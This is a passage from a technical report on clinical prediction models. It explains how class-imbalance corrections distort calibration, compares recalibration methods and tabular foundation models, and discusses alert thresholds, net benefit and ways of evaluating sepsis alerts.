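The model's AUROC is 0.76, the same as for a model that gives every patient the correct risk. It also correctly predicts a total of 59 events. But it gives patient C, the woman with pneumonia, a risk of 3.1% when her true risk is 8%.

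Calibration-in-the-large asks whether the risks are right on average. Its usual measure is the calibration intercept $a$, the amount that would have to be added to every patient's predicted log-odds $L$ to make the predicted number of events match the observed number:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a + L$$

An intercept of 0 is ideal, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. The model in the table has an intercept of 0. The first section's model, which doubled every risk, has an intercept of about −1.0, so its predicted odds are nearly three times too high on average.

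The calibration slope $b$ shows whether the risks are spread out correctly. It comes from a regression that can also stretch or shrink the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a' + bL$$

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. If the slope is below 1, high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, which often happens when a developer fits a model to too few patients. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close to the average. The model in the table has a slope of about 0.5.

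A calibration curve plots actual risk against predicted risk, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The table's curve lies above the diagonal for patients A to D and below it for E. Real patients have an outcome of 0 or 1 rather than a known risk, so analysts estimate the curve by smoothing the outcomes of patients with similar predictions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) caution in *Calibration* that estimating the curve takes a large sample when a team tests a model on outside patients.

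The integrated calibration index (ICI) reduces the curve to one number, the average distance between each prediction $\hat{p}_i$ and the curve $c$:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{p}_i - c(\hat{p}_i)\right|$$

The ICI, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, is 0.054 for the table, or 5.4 percentage points. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, also use the median gap (E50, here 3.5 points) and the 90th percentile (E90, here 13.5 points). They compared logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees for predicting death after a heart attack, and found that these metrics distinguished the models better than visual inspection of the calibration curves. An ICI is hard to interpret without the event rate, because an average gap of one percentage point is small where 30% of patients have the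 event but is a third of the average risk where 3% do.

### What class weights and resampling do to the risks

Developers who worry about a rare outcome often rebalance the training data. Class weights make each patient with the event count $w$ times. Random oversampling duplicates those patients, and random undersampling discards patients without the event. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates artificial event patients. It takes a real one, $x_i$, picks one of the nearest other event patients, $x_j$, and places a new patient at a random point on the line between them:

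$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

More than 34,000 works cite the paper that introduced SMOTE, according to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*.

The effect of a weight on the predicted risk follows from the quantity that training minimises. For patients whose true risk is $p$, a model that predicts $q$ has an average weighted log-loss of

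$$-\,w\,p \ln q \;-\; (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the weight multiplies the predicted odds by $w$. "Balanced" weights give the two classes the same total weight. At an event rate of 3%, that means $w = 97/3$, or about 32, with these results:

| True risk | Predicted risk with balanced weights |
|---|---|
| 0.34% | 10% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 3% | 50% |
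| 10% | 78% |

A hospital with an alert threshold of 10% would therefore flag every patient whose true risk is above 0.34%, even though the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

Duplicating event patients until they make up half the data, or discarding event-free patients until they do, has the same effect in expectation. The natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5, so the calibration intercept should be near −3.5 in all three cases. Real models can differ because a heavily penalised model may not shift fully, and a very flexible one may fit the duplicated patients individually, which limits the effect on everyone else. The effect of SMOTE is harder to predict because it changes the distribution of event patients' predictor values as well as the number of event patients.

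### Evidence from simulations and clinical data

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients and 3 to 24 inputs, and measured performance on 100,000 new patients. After rebalancing, the median calibration intercept was −4.5 or lower at a 1% event rate, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula gives −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

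The corrections did not systematically improve the AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling leaves about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, too few to estimate the weights of 24 inputs.

More flexible models gave mostly similar results. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios with six algorithms, including XGBoost, random forests and support vector machines. No correction gave better calibration on average than leaving the data uncorrected, and almost all led the models to overestimate risk. Random forests with oversampling were often well calibrated in the simulations, but this combination also overestimated risk when the team predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III.

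Rebalancing did improve ranking for some algorithms. At a 2% event rate, undersampling raised the median AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for support vector machines and from 0.78 to 0.82 for random forests, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.79 for XGBoost. Logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.84 without any rebalancing. The artificial data suited logistic regression unusually well, so the gain for random forests could still matter on data with more complicated patterns.

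*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) checked these findings on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Several developers of the original models retrained them, changing only the class balance of the training data. The next table compares the calibration intercepts of four of the models with the intercept the formula predicts for a perfectly balanced training set.

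| Outcome and model | Event rate | Formula | No correction | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.2 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.0 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.1 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
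| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.3 | 0.07 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Undersampling shifted the risks from all four models by close to the predicted amount. TabPFN's weights never change, but a context in which half the patients have the event is enough to raise its risks. Oversampling and SMOTE had less regular effects on the tree models and TabPFN. With SMOTE, TabPFN's calibration slope was 0.48, so its risks were about as extreme as those in the five-patient table, even though its calibration intercept of 0.02 was close to the ideal value of 0.

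Across all the datasets, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The clearest exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in the eICU data, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and its Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The baseline for cardiovascular death is also doubtful, because the "uncorrected" model had an intercept of −3.30 at an event rate of about 3%, roughly what balanced class weights would produce.

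These errors also occur in models developed for hospital use. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* describes a group of models, built for a hospital in Vietnam, whose calibration intercepts ranged from −1.00 to −1.91. It attributes these intercepts to aggressive imbalance correction. A model with an intercept of −1.91 would predict a risk of about 43% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. CatBoost had the best Brier score, 0.085, but giving every patient the average risk of 9.1% would have scored slightly better, at 0.083. The test set included only 13 deaths, so the exact figures are very uncertain.

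Rebalancing can also spoil the test. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications rebalance the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, based on a random sample of 300. Some of SMOTE's artificial patients in the training set then lie close to real ones in the test set, or the test set contains artificial patients, and the measured performance is too high.

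### Moving the threshold or correcting the risks

Supporters of rebalancing can argue that a hospital can easily correct for a wrong risk scale by changing the alert threshold. A model trained with balanced weights at a 3% event rate gives the right alerts if the threshold is 78% instead of 10%. But a nurse who opens the record would still read 78% for a patient whose real risk is 10%.

The same argument removes much of the reason for rebalancing. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues developed models to detect ovarian cancer in premenopausal women, about a fifth of whom had it. At a threshold of 50%, logistic regression without rebalancing detected 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to the cancer rate in the training data gave about the same results as rebalancing and keeping the threshold at 50%. Across both approaches, sensitivity was 69% to 75% and specificity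 was 74% to 78%.

The other remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the finished model's risks to fit a sample from the place of use:

1. Collect the model's predictions and the later outcomes for local patients who played no part in its development.
2. Convert each predicted risk to log-odds, $L$.
3. Use the outcomes to estimate a correction.
4. Apply the correction to every future prediction.

The methods differ in the third step. Intercept recalibration adds the same number to every patient's log-odds so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number. For the model that doubled every risk, this number is about −1.0, which lowers patient E's predicted risk from 60% to 35% and patient A's from 4% to 1.5%. The total is then right, but the individual risks are still slightly too extreme, because the true risks are 30% for patient E and 2% for patient A.

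Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, replaces $L$ with $a' + bL$ and estimates both $a'$ and $b$. Intercept recalibration would change nothing in the five-patient table, because the total is already right. Logistic recalibration gives $a' = -0.72$ and $b = 0.5$. Patient C's log-odds change from −3.44 to −2.44, a risk of 8%, which is correct, and the other four risks are also correct.

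Isotonic recalibration assumes only that the actual risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. It sorts the local patients by predicted risk, merges neighbours wherever the observed event rate falls from one to the next, and gives them their combined rate. Suppose groups A to E, in order of rising predicted risk, each have 100 local patients, with 2, 5, 3, 16 and 31 events. The rates for B and C are out of order, so both groups get 8 in 200, or 4%. The method can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it also fits chance variation in the sample. If none of the 50 lowest-ranked patients in the sample had the event, patients with similarly low predictions would get a risk of zero.

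Intercept recalibration works well when rebalancing has only shifted the log-odds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues recalibrated on their original, unbalanced training data, which brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. For random undersampling or oversampling, the prevalence formula can make the same correction without further fitting. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) found that models corrected in this way were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

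Adjusting only the intercept does not correct a wrong calibration slope. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a 2% event rate, XGBoost had a median slope of 0.84 without correction for class imbalance, 0.25 after oversampling, and 0.22 after SMOTE. Recalibration set the intercepts to zero but left the slopes unchanged, so the predicted risks were right on average but still far too extreme. Their finding that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration therefore applies to a method that adjusts only the intercept.

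*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case that recalibration is enough. Liu tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, most of them unrelated to medicine, and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across ten bands of risk. The error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Platt scaling reduced the SMOTE models' error to 0.021. The prevalence formula did not correct their predicted risks, because SMOTE changes the distribution of inputs among patients who had the event.

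Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so this result does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. Boosted trees were poorly calibrated even without SMOTE, so part of the improvement probably came from fixing their usual overconfidence. Liu also set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, and the average AUROC fell from 0.867 with SMOTE alone to 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of the uncorrected models.

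Class weights did little harm in Liu's tests, with an error of 0.058. But four of the five datasets had at most about three negatives per positive, so the balanced weights were small. The random forests also grew each tree until its final groups were nearly pure, which left the weights little to change. A logistic regression with balanced weights would still give the average patient a risk near 50% when the event rate is 3%.

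### A simulation in which the true risks are known

Leaving the data unbalanced avoids one cause of poor calibration, but a model can still give wrong risks because it has learned from too few patients. Tabular foundation models might help, since they are already trained on millions of artificial tables. Researchers cannot test directly on real data whether they do, because nobody knows a real patient's true risk.

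Ebrahim therefore generated patients from known formulas. The study compares TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with FLIC, a penalised logistic regression. Its protocol, registered in October 2026 before the main run, fixed the comparisons and the rules for judging them. FLIC's penalty keeps its weights from becoming extreme when there are few events, and a final adjustment makes its average predicted risk equal the event rate in the development data. No model used an imbalance correction.

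The core design has 48 scenarios, which combine four development sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients), three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four relationships between the eight inputs and the outcome. In one relationship, each input has a straight-line effect on the log-odds, so logistic regression has exactly the right form. The others include curved effects, interactions between inputs, or a different link between inputs and risk. At an event rate of 10%, predicting every patient's true risk would give an AUROC of 0.80. Ten more scenarios vary the inputs and the curvature. Ebrahim ran each foundation model on 150 to 200 simulated development sets per scenario and tested the predictions on at least 1,000 new patients.

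A set of predictions counted as well calibrated if its average risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at a 3% event rate), its intercept was within 0.1 of zero, and its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. The table shows the share of development sets of 3,000 patients that produced well-calibrated predictions. The ranges cover the four relationships.

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
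|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

At a 3% event rate, a developer with 3,000 patients would have at best an even chance of meeting these conditions. This was true even of logistic regression with the right form, so the limit comes from the number of patients rather than from one kind of model. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model reached an 80% chance of meeting the conditions at any development sample size in the study.

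Foundation models had their clearest advantage in the core scenarios at 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. FLIC's predicted risks were much too extreme there, with a median slope of 0.53 in the straight-line scenario and an average distance from the true risk of 1.9 percentage points. TabPFN-3.5's average distance was 0.5 to 0.75 points smaller than FLIC's across the four relationships. TabICLv2 also did better than FLIC, although its developers specify a minimum of 300 patients. Mitra-v2 was clearly better than FLIC for two of the four relationships.

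In 44 of the 48 scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's average distance from the true risk was equivalent to FLIC's, meaning that the difference lay within a margin fixed in advance. Those margins are wide enough that two methods could count as equivalent despite a useful difference between them. In 12 scenarios, even the true risks counted only as equivalent to FLIC's predictions.

### More inputs, and larger gains

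Eight inputs are few for a hospital model. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 random designs with 4 to 30 inputs, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates of 2% to 40%. The foundation models did better in these designs. Their predictions were closer to the true risk than FLIC's by an average of more than one percentage point in 25% of designs for TabICLv2 and up to 38% for Mitra-v2. FLIC's predictions were closer by that much in none. Most of the gains were in small samples with many inputs, where a logistic regression has the most weights to estimate from the fewest events.

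These percentages come from a statistical model fitted across the random designs, each of which has only one simulated dataset. The model's predictions agreed with the results of just 12 to 15 of the 48 core scenarios. It predicted larger gains at 200 patients than those scenarios showed, and small losses at 3,000 patients, where they showed none. Together, the two parts support a calibration advantage for foundation models in small samples, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Neither part gives a reason to expect better calibration once a hospital has several thousand patients.

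Mitra-v2's figure covers only the 828 designs that fitted in the study computer's graphics memory.

### The effect of one default setting

TabICLv2's poor results at 3,000 patients have a simple explanation. Before it turns its output into a probability, it divides the log-odds by a constant called the temperature. Its developers set this to 0.9, while TabPFN-3.5 uses 1.0 and Mitra-v2 has no such setting. Dividing by 0.9 makes every risk more extreme:

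$$\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} = -3.48, \qquad \frac{-3.48}{0.9} = -3.86$$

A log-odds of −3.86 is a risk of 2.1%, so a risk that should be 3% is predicted as 2.1%. In the simulations with a 3% event rate and 3,000 patients, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points too low.

The temperature setting also limits the calibration slope to about 0.9, even when the model has learned the risks well. Because 0.9 was the lowest slope that counted as good, more data could not help much, and at the lower event rates the share of well-calibrated results fell beyond 1,000 patients. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1.0 and the share rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. The average distance from the true risk fell by up to 0.65 percentage points, or roughly half. The low shares in the table therefore exaggerate how far TabICLv2's risks were from the truth,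 though the error is real and easy to avoid.

The AUROC on a leaderboard would hardly register this setting, but a hospital could see it in the average predicted risk.

### When the event rate differs between populations

Ebrahim then tested the models on real patients from four public datasets. This part is exploratory because the study departed from its protocol in several ways. In two of the comparisons, the event rate differed sharply between the development and test populations:

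- In a stroke trial, the models learned from British patients, 80% of whom died or were dependent on others after six months. In the other countries, 55% did.
- In Norwegian sepsis records, the models learned from admissions that did not meet the current definition of sepsis, with a death rate of 4.9%. The test admissions did meet it, and 19% of those patients died.

Every model's predicted risks were badly wrong for both stroke and sepsis, whatever the size of the development set. The median calibration intercepts were −1.1 to −1.5 for stroke and +1.2 to +1.5 for sepsis, close to the changes in the log-odds of the event rates (−1.2 and +1.5). With an intercept of +1.5, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of about 19%.

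Pretraining on artificial tables did not protect against errors in predicted risk. TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were slightly further off than FLIC in both comparisons, at every development size. The extra error was at most 0.6 percentage points for TabPFN-3.5 and 2.4 for TabICLv2, which is small compared with the 12 to 22 points of error that the models shared.

Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients removed most of the error. The average gap between predicted and observed risk, measured by the ICI, changed as follows for FLIC and the foundation models:

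| Outcome | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Death or dependency after stroke | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Death with sepsis | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |

But these outcomes were common. The 500 local patients would include about 275 who died or were dependent after a stroke, and about 95 who died with sepsis. On a ward with a 3% event rate, 500 patients would include only 15 events, and reaching 95 events would take almost 3,200 patients.

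When the event rate did not change, the results resembled those of the simulation. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's ICI was 0.024 lower than FLIC's after development on 200 patients, but only 0.0005 lower after development on 3,000. In a trauma dataset, the models were tested on 74 hospitals held out from development. Even with 3,000 development patients, every model predicted risks that were too extreme, with median calibration slopes of 0.70 to 0.85.

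### When recalibration does harm

Recalibration replaces the model's own error with the sampling error of the local patients. The standard error of the new intercept is roughly

$$SE(a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\pi\,(1-\pi)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of local patients and $\pi$ their event rate. With 100 patients and an event rate of 10%, it is about 0.33, so chance alone could easily make everyone's odds almost twice as high or half as high as they should be. With 500 patients, it is 0.15, a possible error of about a third. Estimating a slope as well adds further error.

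In the simulations, recalibration reduced error in some cases and increased it in others. With 200 development patients and a 3% event rate, FLIC's average error fell from 1.9 to 0.84 percentage points after recalibration on 500 patients from the same population. With 500 development patients and a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5 started with a lower average error of 1.5 points, but logistic recalibration on 100 patients raised it to 3.5. At that development size, all three recalibration methods made calibration worse when they had only 100 local patients. Isotonic recalibration did worst with both 100 and 500 local patients, probably because it is the most flexible and so the most likely to fit random variation.

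Even with 500 local patients, logistic recalibration increased the average error of FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points when the models had learned from 3,000 patients of the same population. This happened because adjusting the predictions to fit the smaller sample overrode what the models had learned from the larger one. Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when the development sample was small or the population has changed, and no recalibration when a large development sample came from the same population.

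A statistical test is an imperfect guide to which case applies. The Cox test checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. On evaluation sets of 1,000 to 3,334 patients, it detected an average error of five percentage points about 98% of the time, but an error of one point only about 40% of the time. Ebrahim also tried recalibrating models when the Cox test found a problem, then running a second test, EDGE, which Ebrahim helped develop. When EDGE still found a problem after recalibration, it was right in 86% to 88% of cases. When it found none, only about half of the recalibrated models were accurate enough.

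Recalibration cannot separate patients to whom the model gives the same risk. In the earlier example of unrecorded frailty, recalibration at the hospital where half of the fast-breathing patients are frail would give every fast-breathing patient a risk of 18%, although the real risk is 30% for those who are frail and 6% for the rest. The average would be right, but at an alert threshold of 10%, every patient with a 6% risk would still trigger an alert.

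## From risk scores to alerts

A hospital turns a predicted risk into an action by choosing a threshold. Kaiser Permanente's system, for example, sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk of deteriorating within 12 hours exceeds 5% (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*). The woman with pneumonia, whose predicted risk is 8%, would trigger an alert at a 5% threshold but not at 10%. The better threshold depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false alert.

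### The costs behind a threshold

Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a patient who would otherwise have the event, and $C$ the harm of acting on one who would not. For a patient with risk $p$, acting does more good than harm on average if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$. The two are equal at the threshold

$$t = \frac{C}{C + B}$$

If one correct alert is worth nine false ones, $t$ is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

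Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this formula to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 whose cancer doctors detect, so $B$ is 80. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms about 5 in 100, so $C$ is 5 and the threshold is 5/85, or 6%. In the same data, a threshold of 31% gave the fewest wrong classifications, but minimising the number of errors treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would increase specificity from 61% to 85% but lower sensitivity from 98% to 88%, leaving about one cancer in eight undetected.

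The right threshold also depends on what happens after the alert. With the same model, a ward could use a threshold of 5% for an extra check by a nurse and 30% for a call to the intensive-care team. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how the threshold depends on the effectiveness of treatment. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. All of these thresholds assume calibrated risks.

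### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold to put correct and false alerts on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alerts among $N$ patients, and $t/(1-t)$ is the price of a false alert, measured in correct alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with a 3% event rate, a model with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity sends 180 correct alerts and 485 false ones. At a threshold of 10%, a false alert costs one ninth of a correct one:

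$$\frac{180}{10{,}000} - \frac{485}{10{,}000} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} = 0.0180 - 0.0054 = 0.0126$$

This is worth as much as 126 correct alerts with no false ones. At a threshold of 30%, the same calculation gives 0.0180 − 0.0208, or about −0.003. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the alerts would do more harm than good.

| Threshold | False alerts worth one correct alert | Net benefit of the 665 alerts | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
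|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.0154 | −0.021 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0126 | −0.078 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0059 | −0.213 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.0028 | −0.386 |

Every row of the table assumes the same 665 alerts and changes only the weight given to a false alert. If the hospital actually raised its alert threshold to 30%, it would get fewer alerts. With a well-calibrated model, at least 30% of those alerts would be correct on average, so the expected net benefit would not fall below zero.

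Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple way to check the sign. If $s$ is the share of patients flagged, the formula becomes

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(\text{PPV} - t)$$

Alerts are therefore better than flagging nobody exactly when their PPV is above the threshold. Here the PPV is 27%, so alerts are better at a threshold of 10% but not at 30%. Alerts are better than flagging everyone when the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. Of the 9,335 unflagged patients, 120 (1.3%) have the event, so flagging everyone would be better only at thresholds below 1.3%.

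Unlike the AUROC, net benefit falls when a model's risks are wrong. If each patient in the first section's five-patient example is replaced by a group of 100 and the alert threshold is 20%, the correct risks trigger alerts only for group E, and the net benefit is 0.025. Doubling every predicted risk adds alerts for group D, whose true risk is 15%, and halves the net benefit to 0.0125.

### Decision curves and objections to them

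A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Readers look for the strategy with the highest net benefit across all the thresholds a reasonable doctor might choose. On a ward with a 3% event rate, flagging everyone has a negative net benefit at every threshold above 3%, so it is more useful to compare the model with flagging nobody or with the hospital's existing alerts.

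*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview that includes 33 systematic reviews of prognostic and early-warning models, found that these reviews rarely addressed calibration or decision analysis.

Vickers and colleagues answer the objection that nobody knows the right threshold by saying that a reasonable range is enough to draw the decision curve. They add that a model can't guide a decision if nobody can tell whether a risk of 40% is high or low. The range has to be chosen before looking at the curve, however. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a cancer model whose curve looks good only at thresholds of 25% to 50%. Some researchers would recommend using the model at those thresholds. But doctors usually recommend a biopsy at a risk of about 10%, and at that threshold using the model would be worse than giving everyone a biopsy.

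Critics also point out that the net benefit scale is partly arbitrary. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the size of the difference between two models changes if "no event" becomes the outcome of interest, although the better model stays the same. This does little harm when comparing models at one threshold, but it undermines any average over the whole decision curve. Suppose a correct alert is worth 1 at every threshold, and model A leads by 0.002 at a threshold of 10% while model B leads by 0.003 at 30%. If a false alert counts as −1 at every threshold instead, A's lead becomes 0.018 and B's 0.007, so A now has the larger lead. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) criticises the area under the decision curve for this reason, and Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, conclude that researchers need further assumptions to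 compare or combine net benefits across thresholds.

Researchers also disagree about how much statistical uncertainty should matter when choosing a model. The net benefit of 0.0126 has a margin of error of about ±0.003 with 10,000 patients and ±0.008 with 1,000. Hoessly advises showing this uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues argue that it should not decide the choice, just as someone in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is reasonable for a hospital that must choose today between two models it already has, but a hospital that could wait and collect another six months of data needs to know how uncertain the result is.

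On a ward, the most important objection to net benefit is that it treats every false alert as equally harmful. Some monitoring studies cited in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) suggest that staff who receive many false alerts may respond more slowly to the correct ones. The hundredth false alert of the day could then do more harm than the first. A hospital can partly allow for this by also limiting the number of alerts per shift.

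### Two ways to count repeated predictions

So far, this report has covered models that make one prediction per patient, but the Epic Sepsis Model produces almost 400 scores in a four-day stay. Researchers can evaluate such a model per stay, by checking whether it flagged the patient before the predicted event, or per prediction, by checking whether the event followed each score within a set time.

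In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same scores both by patient and by individual prediction. They studied 31,951 stays, including emergency visits, at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine network near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays (3.3%). The hospitals ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model without tuning it locally or showing staff the scores, and the team counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

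The per-stay analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay for patients without sepsis. Every hour from the second hour after admission, the per-prediction analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. It then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

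| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

When the team muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

The gap between the two methods was much smaller in the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, where the AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower when calculated per prediction than per stay. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. The Tufts analysis was also stricter, because it calculated a separate AUROC for each hour and so compared patients only with others who had been in hospital for the same time. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tended to be higher. Pooling all hours raises a model's AUROC because of this pattern, even if the model can't distinguish the newly admitted patients who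 will develop sepsis from those who won't.

### Why the per-stay result can be too high

The per-stay method uses the outcome to select which score to test. Ward staff could not choose that window at the time because they do not know that sepsis will begin in eight hours. The selection also leaves some errors out of the evaluation. If a patient has a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the Monday alert is not counted as an error.

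Sensitivity is also measured over an eight-hour window but specificity over entire stays, so the resulting AUROC does not describe any single decision. Patients without sepsis at Tufts had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. A model with a 2% chance of a false alert each hour, independent of other hours, would wrongly flag about 10% of patients who stay five hours and 62% of those who stay 48. Short stays therefore make specificity higher than it would be on a ward with longer ones.

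A per-stay AUROC can also be biased downward. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on Boston intensive-care data and tested it on 40,132 stays in Berlin. The per-stay AUROC in Berlin was similar to the per-prediction AUROC, which was about 0.67. The per-stay evaluation included patients' scores until the end of their stay (or for seven days) if they did not develop sepsis, but only until onset if they did. This gave patients without sepsis more time to reach a high score by chance. When the team matched the two groups' observation times, the per-stay AUROC rose by 0.08 in Berlin and 0.04 in Boston. A per-stay AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of stay in both groups.

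### Problems with counting every prediction

Per-prediction results depend heavily on the time window. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a four-hour window gave dozens of alerts for each correct one, but a window covering the rest of the stay gave only 4 to 8. With an eight-hour window, an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, although it might have been useful. Counting each prediction separately also means that a patient whose score stays high for ten hours produces 40 alerts, even though a nurse might visit only once.

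Schuler and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that past data don't show how a patient's scores would change after an alert. No alerts went off when the data were collected, so nobody responded to one. On a live ward, the first alert could lead to treatment that changes all the patient's later scores. Schuler and colleagues therefore recommend counting only each patient's first alert. If staff ignore repeat alerts, this gives the right number of alerts, and the number of correct ones is an estimated upper limit on how many events the system could prevent.

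They applied both methods to past data for the Kaiser model:

| Threshold | Alerts, every hour counted | Correct | First alerts only | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,637,960 | 2.4% | 248,356 | 5.9% |
| 4% | 406,987 | 7.1% | 61,753 | 13.5% |

The two columns of correct alerts also use different definitions of "correct". The hourly count requires deterioration within 12 hours, whereas a first alert is correct if the patient deteriorates at any later time in the stay. The first-alert method can therefore count an alert as correct even when it was unrelated to a deterioration five days later.

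A third method measures the share of events that were missed and the share of alerts that were false. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used it for an intensive-care system that mutes further alarms for 30 minutes after each one. It reported the share of circulatory failures that had an alarm in the preceding eight hours, and the share of alarms that were followed by a failure within eight hours. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) uses the same two measures and adds the time between alarm and event. These figures are closer to what staff experience than either AUROC from Tufts, because they account for the muting rule and use the same time window for every patient. They come from past data, so they can't show how patients would respond to earlier treatment.

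This problem doesn't arise in tabular benchmarks, which score each row as a separate case. If the rows are hours of a hospital stay, this is the same as the per-prediction method.

### What muting does

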